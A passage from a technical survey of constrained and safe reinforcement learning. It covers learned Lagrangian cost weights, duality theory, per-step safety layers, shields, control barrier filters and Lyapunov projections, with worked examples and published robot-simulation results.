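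The learned weight is older than deep reinforcement learning. Borkar (2005), in *An actor-critic algorithm for constrained markov decision processes*, analysed a method in which an actor (the policy), a critic (an estimate of the policy's value) and the cost weight all learn together. The analysis relies on the envelope theorem from mathematical economics. Let

g(λ) = max over π of J(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

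be the dual function, the quantity that the right λ minimises. The policy that attains the maximum changes with λ, so one might expect the slope of g to depend on how it changes. According to the theorem it does not. The slope is simply d − C(π) for the current best policy, and the program can measure that by running the policy. In the two-action example, counting per round, g(λ) is 3 − 0.6λ below 2 and 1 + 0.4λ above it. The lowest value is 1.8, at λ = 2.

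Borkar's algorithm stored its values in look-up tables and handled long-run average costs. Bhatnagar (2010), in *An actor–critic algorithm with function approximation*, extended the approach to discounted costs, several constraints and approximate value functions. Two later papers in this line, *Finite-Time Analysis of Three-Timescale Constrained Actor-Critic and Constrained Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2023) and *Improving Sample Complexity of Critic-Actor Algorithms* (2025), study methods with three learning speeds.

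Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, brought the idea to neural networks. Their method, RCPO, also covers limits that a critic cannot learn directly. A critic learns by recursion: the value of a state is the immediate reward plus γ times the value of the next state. A limit on a robot's average torque over an episode does not have this form. RCPO therefore measures cost in two ways. The critic and the actor use a discounted sum of per-step penalties c as a guide, while the weight responds to the original constraint, measured over whole episodes. Writing V for the critic, v for its parameters and C(π) for the constrained quantity, the updates are

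v ← v − η₃ ∂/∂v [r − λc + γV(s′) − V(s)]²,

θ ← θ + η₂ ∇V,

λ ← max{0, λ + η₁(C(π) − d)}.

(The pseudocode in the paper has s in place of s′, but the proof has the correct formula.) The gradient ∇V is the policy gradient for the weighted reward. The critic has to learn fastest, because λ is part of the value it estimates and every change in λ makes that estimate slightly wrong. The actor learns more slowly, and λ changes slowest of all, so that the policy has nearly adapted to one value of λ before the next.

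Tessler and colleagues prove that RCPO converges with probability 1 to a policy that meets the limit. The proof requires learning rates that shrink, but slowly enough that their sums are infinite, and whose ratios η₁/η₂ and η₂/η₃ go to zero. It also assumes that every local minimum of the discounted penalty satisfies the original constraint. This is plausible for torque, since a robot that applies no torque minimises both the penalty and the constrained quantity. If the assumption fails, gradient steps may get stuck at a policy that is over the limit, however large the weight becomes. Even when all the assumptions hold, the resulting policy need not be the best one that meets the limit.

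The experiments follow the theory only loosely. In the robot tasks, the weight's learning rate started at 5 × 10⁻⁷ and each reduction multiplied it by 1 − 10⁻⁹, so a million reductions would lower it by only 0.1 per cent. The critic's learning rate was half the actor's, although the proof requires the critic to learn faster than the actor.

### The Mars rover and six simulated robots

In the first experiment a rover crosses a grid to reach a goal, and shorter paths pass more rocks. The rover moves in the chosen direction 95 per cent of the time and at random otherwise, and hitting a rock ends the episode. The constraint limits the probability of a crash to 1 per cent in one test and 50 per cent in the other. Tessler and colleagues compared RCPO with a primal-dual method that had no penalised critic and estimated everything from complete episodes. RCPO learned faster and varied less between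 runs at both limits, which supports the use of the critic. The weight began at 0.6 to shorten the early phase of training.

The second experiment used six robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator, with a limit of 25 per cent on average torque. Tessler and colleagues used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) for training, with a million steps per run and λ starting at zero. They compared RCPO with fixed weights of 0, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100. The table gives the final reward, with average torque in brackets. It leaves out the weight of 0.00001, which did not meet the limit on any robot.

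| Robot | λ = 0 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 100 | RCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 94.4 (30.4%) | 16.5 (32.8%) | 11.7 (2.4%) | 72.7 (24%) |
| Walker2d | 3,364.1 (24.6%) | 823.5 (13.6%) | 266.1 (17.8%) | 591.6 (25.2%) |
| Hopper | 2,610.7 (31.5%) | 865.9 (15.7%) | 329.4 (14.3%) | 1,138.5 (26%) |
| Humanoid | 617.1 (28.6%) | 1,151.8 (28.5%) | 119.4 (30.5%) | 606.1 (24.3%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,989.5 (37.8%) | −0.4 (13.9%) | −2.4 (13.9%) | 1,547.1 (26.7%) |
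| Ant | 1,313.1 (36.7%) | 1,012.2 (16.6%) | 957.2 (16.7%) | 1,031.5 (15.2%) |

RCPO met the limit on three robots and ended at most 1.7 percentage points above it on the other three. Its advantage was clearest on HalfCheetah, where a fixed weight of 0.1 was enough to stop the robot from running at all, while RCPO kept about half the unconstrained reward at close to the permitted torque.

On Walker2d, PPO with no penalty used 24.6 per cent torque and got more than five times the reward RCPO did, so the torque limit should not have reduced reward. RCPO also started with no penalty (λ = 0). It may have done worse because the walker exceeded the limit earlier in training, which raised λ, and the policy never recovered.

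The Ant result is also weaker than it looks. The standard Ant task gives a bonus of 1 for each step the robot survives, for up to 1,000 steps. Scores close to 1,000 may come from an ant that hardly moves, and RCPO's torque of 15.2 per cent, far below the limit, is consistent with this. HalfCheetah has no survival bonus, so a robot that stands still scores about zero.

The comparison shows that one weight has very different effects on different robots. It is weaker evidence on whether a carefully tuned fixed weight could match a learned one, because the fixed weights were factors of 1,000 and 10,000 apart. CPO's fixed-penalty experiment had a similar gap. The Humanoid results also suggest a lot of noise, because reward was higher with a weight of 0.1 than with no penalty, and torque was highest at a weight of 100.

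### PPO-Lagrangian and SAC-Lagrangian

Two other combinations became standard baselines. Both learn reward and cost with separate critics, so neither critic goes out of date when λ changes.

PPO-Lagrangian adds a cost weight to PPO, a simpler relative of TRPO that replaces the trust region with clipping. Let w = π(a|s)/πₖ(a|s) be the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, and let  = A(s, a) − λA_C(s, a) be its weighted advantage. The policy minimises

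−E[ min( wÂ, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â ) ],

where clip limits w to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, and ε is often 0.2. Once an action with a positive weighted advantage has become 20 per cent more likely, the loss offers no further gain from raising its probability until the agent has collected new episodes. The weight has its own loss,

−λ(Ĉ − d),

where Ĉ is the average cost of the latest episodes. A gradient step on this loss is the primal-dual update above. Implementations differ in detail. Some clip only the reward term, and many divide  by 1 + λ, which keeps a large weight from making the policy's steps larger.

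SAC-Lagrangian builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), which stores past experience in a replay buffer and reuses it many times. SAC also pays the policy a bonus for randomness, −α log π(a|s), with its own weight α. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, set out the losses in full. With Q for the reward critic and Q_C for the cost critic, they are

reward critic: ½ E[ Q(s, a) − r − γ(Q(s′, a′) − α log π(a′|s′)) ]²,

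cost critic: ½ E[ Q_C(s, a) − c − γQ_C(s′, a′) ]²,

policy: −E[ Q(s, a) − α log π(a|s) − λQ_C(s, a) ],

weight: E[ λ(d − Q_C(s, a)) ].

The program sets λ = log(1 + eˣ) and adjusts x, which keeps λ positive without a cut-off at zero. It can also use a similar loss to adjust α and keep the policy's randomness above a chosen minimum.

The randomness bonus removes the sudden switch in the two-action example. With α fixed at 0.1, the best policy chooses the risky action with probability 1/(1 + e^((λ − 2)/0.1)). This probability falls smoothly as λ rises and equals 0.4 at λ ≈ 2.04, so a single weight now produces the right policy. But when α is small, a slight error in the weight still changes the policy a great deal.

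SAC-Lagrangian's weight depends on the cost critic's estimates, whereas PPO-Lagrangian measures the cost of fresh episodes. If the critic underestimates cost, λ falls when it should rise. The weight's loss above also averages Q_C over all the states in the buffer, although the limit d applies to the expected cost from the start of an episode. If agents start far from danger and approach it later, this average can be higher than the cost from the start, which makes the weight larger than necessary.

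*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) describes SAC-Lagrangian as more sample-efficient than CPO but subject to biased value estimates, and PPO-Lagrangian as more stable but in need of more data. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019), in *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*, found a similar pattern with DDPG, which, like SAC, reuses old experience. In most of their experiments, DDPG-based methods learned faster, while PPO-based methods controlled the cost better.

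### Why the right weight exists

These algorithms rely on the dual problem having the same answer as the constrained problem. In general optimisation problems, the minimum of g(λ) can be well above the best return within the limit, and the difference is called the duality gap. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved that this gap is zero for constrained reinforcement learning if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy satisfies every limit with room to spare (Slater's condition). For finite problems this already followed from linear programming, but the 2019 theorem covers continuous states and actions.

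The result is surprising at first because return is not a concave function of the policy. Suppose an agent turns left or right twice and earns 1 if both turns are the same. A policy that always turns left earns 1, as does one that always turns right. Averaging their action probabilities in every state gives a coin toss at each turn, which earns 0.5 on average.

Averaging the two occupancy measures gives a different policy. It chooses left or right with equal probability at the first turn and then continues in the same direction, because only the always-left policy visits the state that follows a left turn. This policy has a return of 1, the average of the two original returns.

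The proof generalises this observation. Let P(d) be the best return under cost limit d, and consider the best policies for two limits d₁ and d₂. The set of occupancy measures is convex, so some policy has the average of their two measures. Return and cost are linear in the measure, so this policy earns the average of P(d₁) and P(d₂), and its cost is at most the average of d₁ and d₂. The same holds for any other weighting, so P is concave.

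A concave curve has a straight line that touches it at d and lies on or above it everywhere else. Let λ be the slope of that line. Every policy then satisfies J(π) ≤ P(d) + λ(C(π) − d), so g(λ) ≤ P(d). Since g(λ) is never below P(d), the two are equal. Slater's condition ensures that such a line with finite slope exists; a vertical line would correspond to an infinite weight. The slope λ is the extra return that one more unit of permitted cost would allow. In the two-action example, P(d) = 1 + 2d per round for limits up to 1, so the right weight is 2.

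*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the theorem to rule out non-convexity as the reason weighted rewards sometimes fail. The remaining difficulties are the limits of what a policy network can represent and the step from the right weight to a good policy.

### What a neural network loses

The theorem assumes that the learner can choose any policy. Paternain and colleagues also treat policies with parameters θ, provided that these can imitate every policy closely. Their condition is that, for any policy, some θ keeps the summed absolute difference in action probabilities at or below ε in every state. They show that the occupancy measures then differ by at most ε/(1 − γ) in total, and conclude that the parametrised dual value falls short of the true optimum by at most

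(B₀ + ‖λ‖₁B) ε/(1 − γ).

Here B₀ and B bound the rewards and costs per step, and ‖λ‖₁ is the sum of the optimal weights for a slightly tighter problem.

For returns defined as discounted sums, as in the paper, this bound is too small by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), because converting occupancy measures into returns requires dividing by 1 − γ again. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step until it slips into a dead state, where it earns nothing, and that γ is 0.99 and the cost limit never matters. A policy that never slips returns 100. If the network cannot bring the per-step probability of slipping below 0.005, then ε is 0.01, and the best achievable return is about 67. The printed bound would guarantee a return of at least 99. The corrected bound, with (1 − γ)² in the denominator, guarantees only a return of at least 0. The gap still vanishes as ε goes to zero, but for long horizons the network has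 to be far more accurate than the printed formula implies.

Many networks do not meet the condition for any small ε. As Paternain and colleagues acknowledge, a typical policy network outputs only the mean of a distribution, and sometimes its variance, so it cannot approximate an arbitrary distribution over actions. Suppose the network in the two-action example can only choose the safe action every time or the risky action every time. The dual value is still 1.8, but the best policy within the limit earns 1, and no choice of weight removes this gap of 0.8.

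Paternain and colleagues illustrate the theory with an agent that has to cross a river by one of two bridges. The shorter route uses an unsafe bridge, which the agent must avoid with 99 per cent probability. When the program found the exact best path for each weight, the duality gap practically vanished. When it took a single policy-gradient step per weight, the gap shrank more slowly and only got close to zero. The agent learned to use the safe bridge in both cases. Making the policy treat groups of neighbouring grid cells alike widened the gap, and with the coarsest grouping the agent could not learn the task.

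### No promise of safety during training

A zero duality gap means that the primal and dual problems have the same optimal value, but it does not guarantee that the policies the agent runs on the way to the optimum meet the limit. In the two-action example, the dual value is 1.86 at λ = 1.9 and 1.84 at λ = 2.1, both close to the optimum of 1.8. However, the policy at λ = 1.9 breaks the limit because it always plays the risky action, while the policy at λ = 2.1 never plays it.

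The convergence theorem in the same paper assumes that, for every weight, a reinforcement learning algorithm finds a policy whose weighted return is within δ of the best. The number of weight updates needed is then at most (λ₀ − λ*)²/(2η × tolerance), where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ* is the right one. Each update requires a full training run. The theorem guarantees that g(λ) ends up close to the optimum, but gives no guarantee about the cost of the agent's policy at that point.

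Experiments show the same problem. Chow and colleagues tuned primal-dual versions of DDPG and PPO and ran them on simulated robots with ten random seeds. The cost kept moving back and forth across the limit, while their own methods quickly brought it below. Yang, Simão and colleagues likewise warn that SAC-Lagrangian finds a safe policy only at the end of training and may be unsafe until then. Unsafe behavior during training matters much more on a physical machine than in a simulator.

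A learned weight normally controls only the average cost, so individual steps can still exceed a limit. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) makes the weight a function of the state, so the penalty can rise in the states where the policy breaks a per-step limit. This requires training a second network to output the weight.

### Setting up and tuning the weight

The main practical advantage of a cost weight is that it requires few changes to the underlying algorithm. The program replaces r with r − λc and updates one extra number, λ. This works for both Q-learning and policy gradients. CPO, by contrast, needs a constrained subproblem, a conjugate gradient solver and a line search, and Chow and colleagues point out that it cannot learn from old experience. An algorithm with a replay buffer should store r and c separately, because a stored r − λc keeps the value λ had when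 the agent collected it.

The learning rate η is harder to choose. In the two-action example, lowering it from 0.5 to 0.05 lengthens the opening run of risky rounds from 7 to 67. Raising it shortens that run and does no harm, because the learner responds to each new weight at once. But a neural network takes many updates to respond, so with a high η the weight climbs far beyond the right value before the cost begins to fall, and the policy then becomes much too cautious. This is the practical reason for updating the weight more slowly than the policy. Later researchers replaced the simple update with PID control, a standard feedback rule from engineering, and *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) still proposed new controllers to reduce this oscillation.

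The starting weight involves a similar trade-off. If λ starts at 10 in the example, with η = 0.5, the learner plays safe for 40 rounds before the weight falls to 2. In their robot experiments, Chow and colleagues found that too large a starting weight made the policy overly conservative and too small a one led to more violations. They chose the starting weight by grid search, which brings back some of the tuning that a learned weight was supposed to replace. In their simulated navigation task, where a robot had to limit the energy of its collisions, the primal-dual method was still sensitive to its starting values. It reached the goal less often than their methods, and its results varied more. None of the methods got the collision energy below the limit.

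Reward scale affects all of these settings. Tessler and colleagues call RCPO "reward agnostic", meaning that it does not depend on the scale of the reward, and this is true of the policy it aims for. In the two-action example, multiplying every reward by 10 raises the right weight from 2 to 20 and leaves the best policy unchanged. But if η stays at 0.5, the learner plays risky for 67 rounds before it first plays safe. To restore the original behaviour, the designer has to multiply η by 10 as well.

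The useful range of weights also differs between tasks. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests eight fixed weights from 0.3 to 1,000 in five simulated environments. Agents kept more than 75 per cent of their unpenalised return at weights up to 1 in a small navigation task called DarkRoom, up to 10 for a simulated car and for HalfCheetah, and up to 30 for Ant and a simple point robot.

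Beyond that range, an agent may stop acting, as the HalfCheetah agent did in the RCPO experiments. Tessler and colleagues attribute this to the way reward grows during training. A robot that has not yet learned to run earns almost no reward for trying but is penalized for torque immediately, so it learns to stand still under a penalty that would suit a robot that can already run well.

A learned weight can in principle correct this, because λ falls whenever the cost is below the limit, but the correction may come too late. In the two-action example, the policy gradient for a network that outputs p through a logistic function is proportional to p(1 − p)(2 − λ). At p = 0.001, the factor p(1 − p) is about 240 times smaller than at p = 0.4, so even a weight of zero raises the probability of the risky action only slowly.

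## Safety layers that correct each action, 2018 and 2019

A cost weight influences a policy only through training, so an agent may exceed the limit for some time before the weight takes effect. A safety layer instead corrects each action just before the agent executes it. In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) designed one for physical systems such as datacentre cooling, where temperatures and pressures must stay below their limits at every step, both during and after training. These per-step constraints are stricter than those CPO and RCPO address.

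### A linear model of the next step

A safety signal is a measured quantity with an upper limit, such as a temperature. Let z(s) be its value in state s and L its limit. The layer predicts the next value as

z(s′) ≈ z(s) + g(s)·a.

Each entry of the vector g(s) gives the change in the signal per unit of one component of the action. A small neural network computes g(s), so the entries can differ between states, but within each state the prediction is linear in a.

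The program fits this network to recorded transitions by least squares. Dalal and colleagues recorded 1,000 episodes of random actions for each task. They found that ten hidden neurons were sufficient and that further fitting during reinforcement learning brought no benefit. Because fitting requires only single transitions, the records can come from any source, including human operators whose rules can't be written as a formula.

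When the agent repeated one random action throughout each episode, the model fitted its data more closely, but the safety layer performed worse. Dalal and colleagues conclude that varied actions in the data matter more than a close fit, so a designer cannot judge a layer by the model's test error alone.

### The smallest correction

Let u be the proposed action. The layer looks for the closest action that meets every limit according to the model:

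minimise ½‖a − u‖² subject to zᵢ(s) + gᵢ(s)·a ≤ Lᵢ for every limit i.

This is a quadratic program, a problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. General solvers for such problems are iterative. If only one constraint matters, however, the solution is a formula:

a = u − m g(s), with m = max{0, (z(s) + g(s)·u − L)/‖g(s)‖²}.

The numerator is the predicted excess over the limit. Suppose the policy outputs (1, 1), the sensitivity g is (1, 2), the current signal is 0 and the limit is 1. The predicted signal is 1 + 2 = 3, which is 2 too high, and ‖g‖² is 5, so the multiplier m is 2/5 = 0.4. The executed action is (1, 1) − 0.4 × (1, 2) = (0.6, 0.2), and its predicted signal is 1, equal to the limit. The second component changes twice as much as the first because the signal is twice as sensitive to it.

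Like the cost weight λ, m is a Lagrange multiplier, but the layer computes a new value of m for every action. The calculation takes three lines of code. Dalal and colleagues had first tried a network that took both the state and the action as input. With that network, the program had to search for each correction by gradient descent, which was slow and numerically unstable and required tuning a penalty weight for each limit.

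### Four simulated tasks

In the two Ball tasks, the agent sets the velocity of a ball that chases a moving target, along a line in Ball-1D and inside a cube in Ball-3D. In the two Spaceship tasks, the agent controls a ship's thrust and earns 1,000 points for reaching a fixed target and nothing otherwise. Spaceship-Corridor has two parallel walls, and Spaceship-Arena has four walls that form a diamond. Leaving the cube or touching a wall ends the episode.

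Dalal and colleagues trained all agents with DDPG. Some used DDPG alone, some added the safety layer, and others added reward shaping, which gave a fixed penalty for coming within some margin of a boundary. The penalty was 1 in Ball and 1,000 in Spaceship. They tried six margins from 0.08 to 0.23, with ten random seeds each, and kept the best margin for each task.

With the safety layer, there were no violations in any of the four tasks, for any of the ten seeds. With reward shaping, a significant share of episodes ended in a violation at every margin, and the best margin varied between tasks with no pattern. The baselines' violations are shown only as curves, without exact counts. Agents with the safety layer also learned faster. In both Spaceship tasks they were the only ones that converged, probably because the others kept hitting walls before they could find the target.

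The plotted count of zero violations comes from evaluation episodes, one after each training episode. It excludes the 1,000 random-action episodes per task, which could also end in violations. Dalal and colleagues reply that real plants have a cautious backup controller that takes over near the limit, so the records can come from normal operation. The layer also used tighter limits than those used to count violations. It began correcting the ball 0.1 from the edge of a cube of side 1, and the ship 0.05 from the wall of a corridor of width 1.

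The comparison with reward shaping is fairly narrow, since only the margin varied and the penalty size stayed fixed. The baselines did not include CPO or a learned cost weight.

### When one step is too late

The layer predicts only one step ahead, so it can only prevent violations that one action, or a few, can still avert. The ball's violations are of this kind because the agent sets its velocity directly. The spaceship has inertia, so if it can decelerate at a rate b, it needs a distance of v²/2b to stop from speed v. A gap of 0.05 is therefore enough only for speeds below √(0.1b). Zhao, He and colleagues (2024) make the same objection in *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, using the example of a vehicle that is still safe but is approaching an obstacle too fast to stop, so no action can keep it safe.

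The model also has no term for motion that continues by itself, so for a = 0 it predicts no change in the signal, although a ship with its engines off keeps coasting. Suppose the ship is at position 0.92, the layer's limit is 0.95, the speed is 0.5 per second and a step lasts 0.1 seconds. With no thrust, the model predicts 0.92, but the ship reaches 0.97. Once the ship is past 0.95, the formula gives a very large reverse thrust, because thrust moves the ship so little within one step. The layer therefore works like an emergency brake, and the gap of 0.05 gives it room to act.

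Real actuators also have limits, which the quadratic program above omits. In the worked example, let each component of the action lie between −1 and 1, and let the current signal be 3.5. The formula returns (−0.1, −1.2). Clipping this to the permitted range gives (−0.1, −1), which leaves the signal at 1.4, over the limit of 1. The permitted action (−0.5, −1) would have met the limit. If the current signal is 5, no permitted action can bring it below 2.

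Smoothness matters because the model has only one slope per state. Contact between a robot and an object can change a force abruptly, and a slope fitted to gentler motion would then predict the force poorly. Zhao and colleagues object more generally that a linear model does not describe most dynamics. A designer who could bound the prediction error could subtract that bound from the limit. However, least-squares fitting does not give such a bound, and Dalal and colleagues prove nothing about the true system.

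### Several limits at once

The formula assumes that at most one constraint is active at the solution. Dalal and colleagues argue that this is reasonable for an agent among obstacles, because only one obstacle is nearest at a time. They report no trouble near corners.

The layer's rule for choosing which constraint to correct can fail even when only one constraint is active, as the rule assumes. The layer computes m for every limit and corrects for the one with the largest m, but m depends on the units of the signal. For example, if a one-dimensional proposed action is 3 and the limits are a ≤ 1 and 10a ≤ 5, the values of m are 2 and 0.25. The layer picks the first limit and returns 1, which breaks the second. The correct action is 0.5, where only the second constraint is active. Choosing the largest m‖g‖, the distance to each boundary, fixes this. The error would do little harm in the Ball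 tasks, where all the signals are distances, but it could matter for signals with different scales, such as temperatures and pressures.

Correcting an action to meet one limit can also make it violate another. *Exactness Certificates for Closed-Form CBF Safety-Filter Projections* (Goel, 2026) shows that when the proposal violates just one limit, the formula is exact if that limit's sensitivity vector has a non-negative inner product with each of the others. Suppose the worked example also has the limit a₁ − a₂ ≤ 0.2. The proposal (1, 1) satisfies this limit, but the corrected action (0.6, 0.2) violates it. Goel's condition fails here because the inner product of (1, 2) and (1, −1) is −1. The closest action to the proposal that meets both limits is about (0.47, 0.27), where both are active.

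Dalal and colleagues suggest treating the smaller of two wall distances as a single signal. This gave similar results in a brief test on Ball-1D. But halfway between the walls, movement in either direction reduces that distance, so no single slope describes how it changes there.

### OptLayer and the full quadratic program

Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana (2017) had avoided the one-constraint assumption a year earlier in *OptLayer*. Their layer for a six-joint industrial arm solves the full quadratic program with an interior-point method, which typically converges in about five iterations.

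Most of the constraints come from the robot's published description. An action is a change in joint angles over one time step, so a speed limit becomes a limit on the action, and a position limit becomes a limit on the action plus the current angle. Expressing torque limits in terms of the action requires the arm's equations of motion. For collisions, the layer limits how fast the distance between two objects may shrink, and requires the distance to grow once it falls below a safety threshold. The arm had 36 joint constraints and 20 collision constraints.

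Dalal and colleagues object that an iterative solver takes a lot of computation, but on this arm it added only 4 milliseconds to a 60-millisecond step. They consider the alternative of checking every possible set of active constraints reasonable only when few constraints can be active. With 56 constraints and six joints, that would mean checking up to 37 million combinations.

When a safety layer changes an action, the learning algorithm has to credit the reward either to the proposed action or to the corrected one. Pham and colleagues compared four rules for doing this over 7,000 simulated episodes in which the arm had to reach a target past an obstacle.

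| Executed action | Action used for learning | Episodes to an average reward of 700 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Proposal | 5,350 | 7 h 53 min |
| Correction | Proposal | 4,950 | 8 h 49 min |
| Correction | Correction | not reached | – |
| Correction | Both, with a penalty on the proposal | 3,250 | 5 h 48 min |

The arm never collided when it executed corrected actions, whereas the agent without the safety layer did not learn to avoid collisions. Learning from corrections alone failed, probably because the corrected actions were too different from those the policy would have chosen. The penalty in the last row grows with how far the proposed action breaks the constraints.

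Pham and colleagues then trained a real arm from scratch on a simpler task, with a fixed target and a cake as the obstacle. The arm did not touch the cake in six hours. OptLayer guarantees that each action meets the constraints as the designer wrote them, provided that such an action exists. It requires a correct model of the robot and, to avoid obstacles, cameras that locate them accurately.

### Shields that plan ahead

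A shield can prevent violations more than one step ahead because a program computes it from a formal model before training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) starts from rules in temporal logic, a language for statements about sequences of events. The method also needs an abstraction, a coarse finite-state model that allows for everything the real environment might do. The program treats safety as a game in which the environment makes the worst possible moves, and finds every state from which the agent can always avoid breaking a rule. The shield permits only actions that are certain to lead to such states.

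Their example is a water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, up to 1 litre per second flows out, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, since three seconds of maximum inflow could add 6 litres. At 95 litres, a layer that checked only the next second would predict at most 97 litres and allow the valve to open. The valve would then have to stay open for three seconds, and the level could reach 101 litres.

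Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the rules hold as long as the environment behaves as the abstraction allows, and that the shield forbids an action only when the abstraction cannot rule out a violation. A coarser abstraction therefore leads to more forbidden actions. The shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions or replace unsafe actions after the agent chooses them. In the second case, it has to stay in place after training because the final policy may still propose unsafe actions.

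The experiments covered two grid worlds, a simulated car, the Atari game Seaquest and the water tank. Computing a shield took at most two seconds in the cases with reported times. Shielded agents broke no rules, and most learned faster than unshielded ones. However, the conditions were favourable because the grid worlds had exact abstractions, and in Seaquest the shield read its inputs from the simulator's internal state while the agent saw only the screen. Alshiekh and colleagues say the main drawback of shielding is that it needs an approximate model.

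### Barrier-function filters

Control engineers had developed a similar filter for continuous systems. They describe the safe states by a function h(x) that is zero or positive in safe states and negative elsewhere. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, require that h never fall too quickly. In the simplest form the condition is

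dh/dt ≥ −αh, with α > 0.

If h is a robot's distance to a wall in metres and α is 2 per second, the robot may approach at 1 metre per second from 0.5 metres away, but only at 0.2 metres per second from 0.1 metres. The distance can shrink no faster than exponentially, so it never reaches zero. Engineers describe a set that the system cannot leave as forward-invariant.

For a system whose motion is dx/dt = f(x) + B(x)u, the condition is linear in the control u. The filter, as *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) sets it out, solves

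minimise ‖u − u₀‖² subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + B(x)u) ≥ −αh(x),

where u₀ is the proposed control. With one constraint and no actuator limits, this is the same projection as in the safety layer, but the term f(x) covers the coasting that the safety layer's model leaves out. (OptLayer's collision constraint has the same form as the barrier condition.) Inertia can also enter through h. For a vehicle that can brake at a rate b, the designer can set h to the distance minus v²/2b, which is positive only while the vehicle can still stop.

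Ames and colleagues applied the method to cruise control and lane keeping in simulation. In the quadratic program, safety is a hard constraint and the driving goal is a soft one, so a car behind a slower vehicle drops below its set speed to keep a safe distance.

Finding a suitable h is the hard part. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) note in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* that the quadratic program may have no solution when safety and actuator limits conflict, and they give tests that rule this out for certain linear systems. According to *Exact-Safe MPPI* (2026), when there are several barriers, enforcing only one active barrier does not generally satisfy the rest. If the system reaches several boundaries at once, a solution exists only if some control satisfies all their conditions.

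*End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions* (Cheng, Orosz and colleagues, 2019) combined such a filter with TRPO and DDPG. The filter works in discrete time and requires h(s′) ≥ (1 − η)h(s), with η between 0 and 1. The method starts from a rough model of the dynamics and learns that model's error with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. The filter then assumes nearly the worst error consistent with the data. If no permitted action meets the condition, it allows the smallest possible shortfall.

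In one test, a pendulum had to stay within 1 radian of upright although the initial model's mass and length were 40 per cent too large. In another, the agent drove the fourth of five cars and had to keep 2 metres from its neighbours. The filtered agents never left the safe set in either test. Without the filter, TRPO and DDPG left it by a wide margin while learning to balance the pendulum, and almost all their car trials included collisions.

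Cheng and colleagues state that the system stays safe with probability 1 − δ if the quadratic program can always be solved without a shortfall. Their example of 95 per cent confidence at two standard deviations applies to a single state. The interval generally has to be wider to give the same confidence across all the states the agent visits. They also assume that the designer supplies a valid safe set, which they acknowledge is difficult to compute.

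### The price of a per-step rule

Shields and barrier filters can prevent failures that a limit on average cost would allow, but they are a poor substitute for that limit when the goal is to control the average. In the two-action example, a per-step cap of 0.4 lowers the reward per step from 1.8 to 1.

No single cap on individual actions leads to the best policy, which takes the risky action 40 per cent of the time. Any cap below 1 forbids the risky action, so the average cost is 0, although 0.4 is permitted. With a cap of 1 or more, a reward-maximising agent always takes the risky action, and the average cost is 1.

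### Lyapunov projections for cumulative cost

Chow and colleagues adapted the safety layer to limits on expected cumulative cost. They borrow the idea of a Lyapunov function from control theory, where it proves that a system remains stable, and use it to turn one limit on the whole episode into a condition at each state. The method starts from a policy π that is already within the limit d. The unused part of the limit, spread over all steps, is

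e = (1 − γ)(d − C(π)).

At every state, the new policy may raise the expected future cost by at most e compared with the old one. This means that the old policy's cost advantage A_C(s, a), averaged over the new policy's actions, must not exceed e. By the identity behind CPO, the total cost then rises by at most e/(1 − γ), which equals the unused part of the allowed cost. Because the condition holds in every state, this bound holds whichever states the new policy visits, whereas CPO relies on the new policy visiting states similar to those the old one visited.

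In the two-action example, suppose the old policy plays risky with probability 0.35. Its cost is 35, which is 5 below the limit of 40, so e is 0.01 × 5 = 0.05. The new policy may therefore raise the probability to 0.4, which is the best value and one that no per-step cap could achieve.

For continuous actions, the layer replaces the condition by a linear one. With b for the old policy's action and g now for the slope of the cost critic at b, the corrected action is

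a = u − m g, with m = max{0, (g·(u − b) − e)/‖g‖²}.

(The paper prints a plus sign before m, which would double the predicted excess instead of removing it.) This is Dalal and colleagues' formula with a forecast of long-term cost in place of the next signal. It needs a safe starting policy and an accurate cost critic, but no model of the dynamics. If the critic and the linear approximation were exact, every updated policy would stay within the limit on expected cost, though individual steps and episodes could still exceed it.

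Chow and colleagues' second method projects the policy's weights instead of its actions. It averages the condition over sampled states, because no program can impose it separately at infinitely many states. Averaging gives the same linear constraint that CPO uses, but loses the protection at individual states. In many tests on simulated robots, projecting actions led to faster learning and fewer violations than projecting weights.

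Both methods also have a recovery rule that reduces cost when errors push the policy over the limit. This rule may account for much of their success. According to *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization* (2021), such backtracking can explain why earlier methods nearly met their constraints.

Chow and colleagues also trained a policy with action projection in simulation, then ran it on a real Fetch robot in an office. The robot travelled 500 metres over five repetitions of 12 tasks and avoided furniture and people. It wobbled in a way the simulated robot had not, probably because its wheels slipped on the floor, and it sometimes stopped when it found no clear path.

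## Safety Gym and later benchmark comparisons, from 2019

Until 2019, researchers usually tested a new constrained method on tasks they chose themselves, which made results from different papers hard to compare. On 21 November 2019, OpenAI released *Safety Gym*, a set of simulated robot tasks with separate rewards and costs. Ray, Achiam and Amodei used it in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) to compare CPO with learned cost weights. CPO did much worse than in the 2017 paper's experiments, although Achiam was a lead author of both papers.

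### Robots, tasks and hazards

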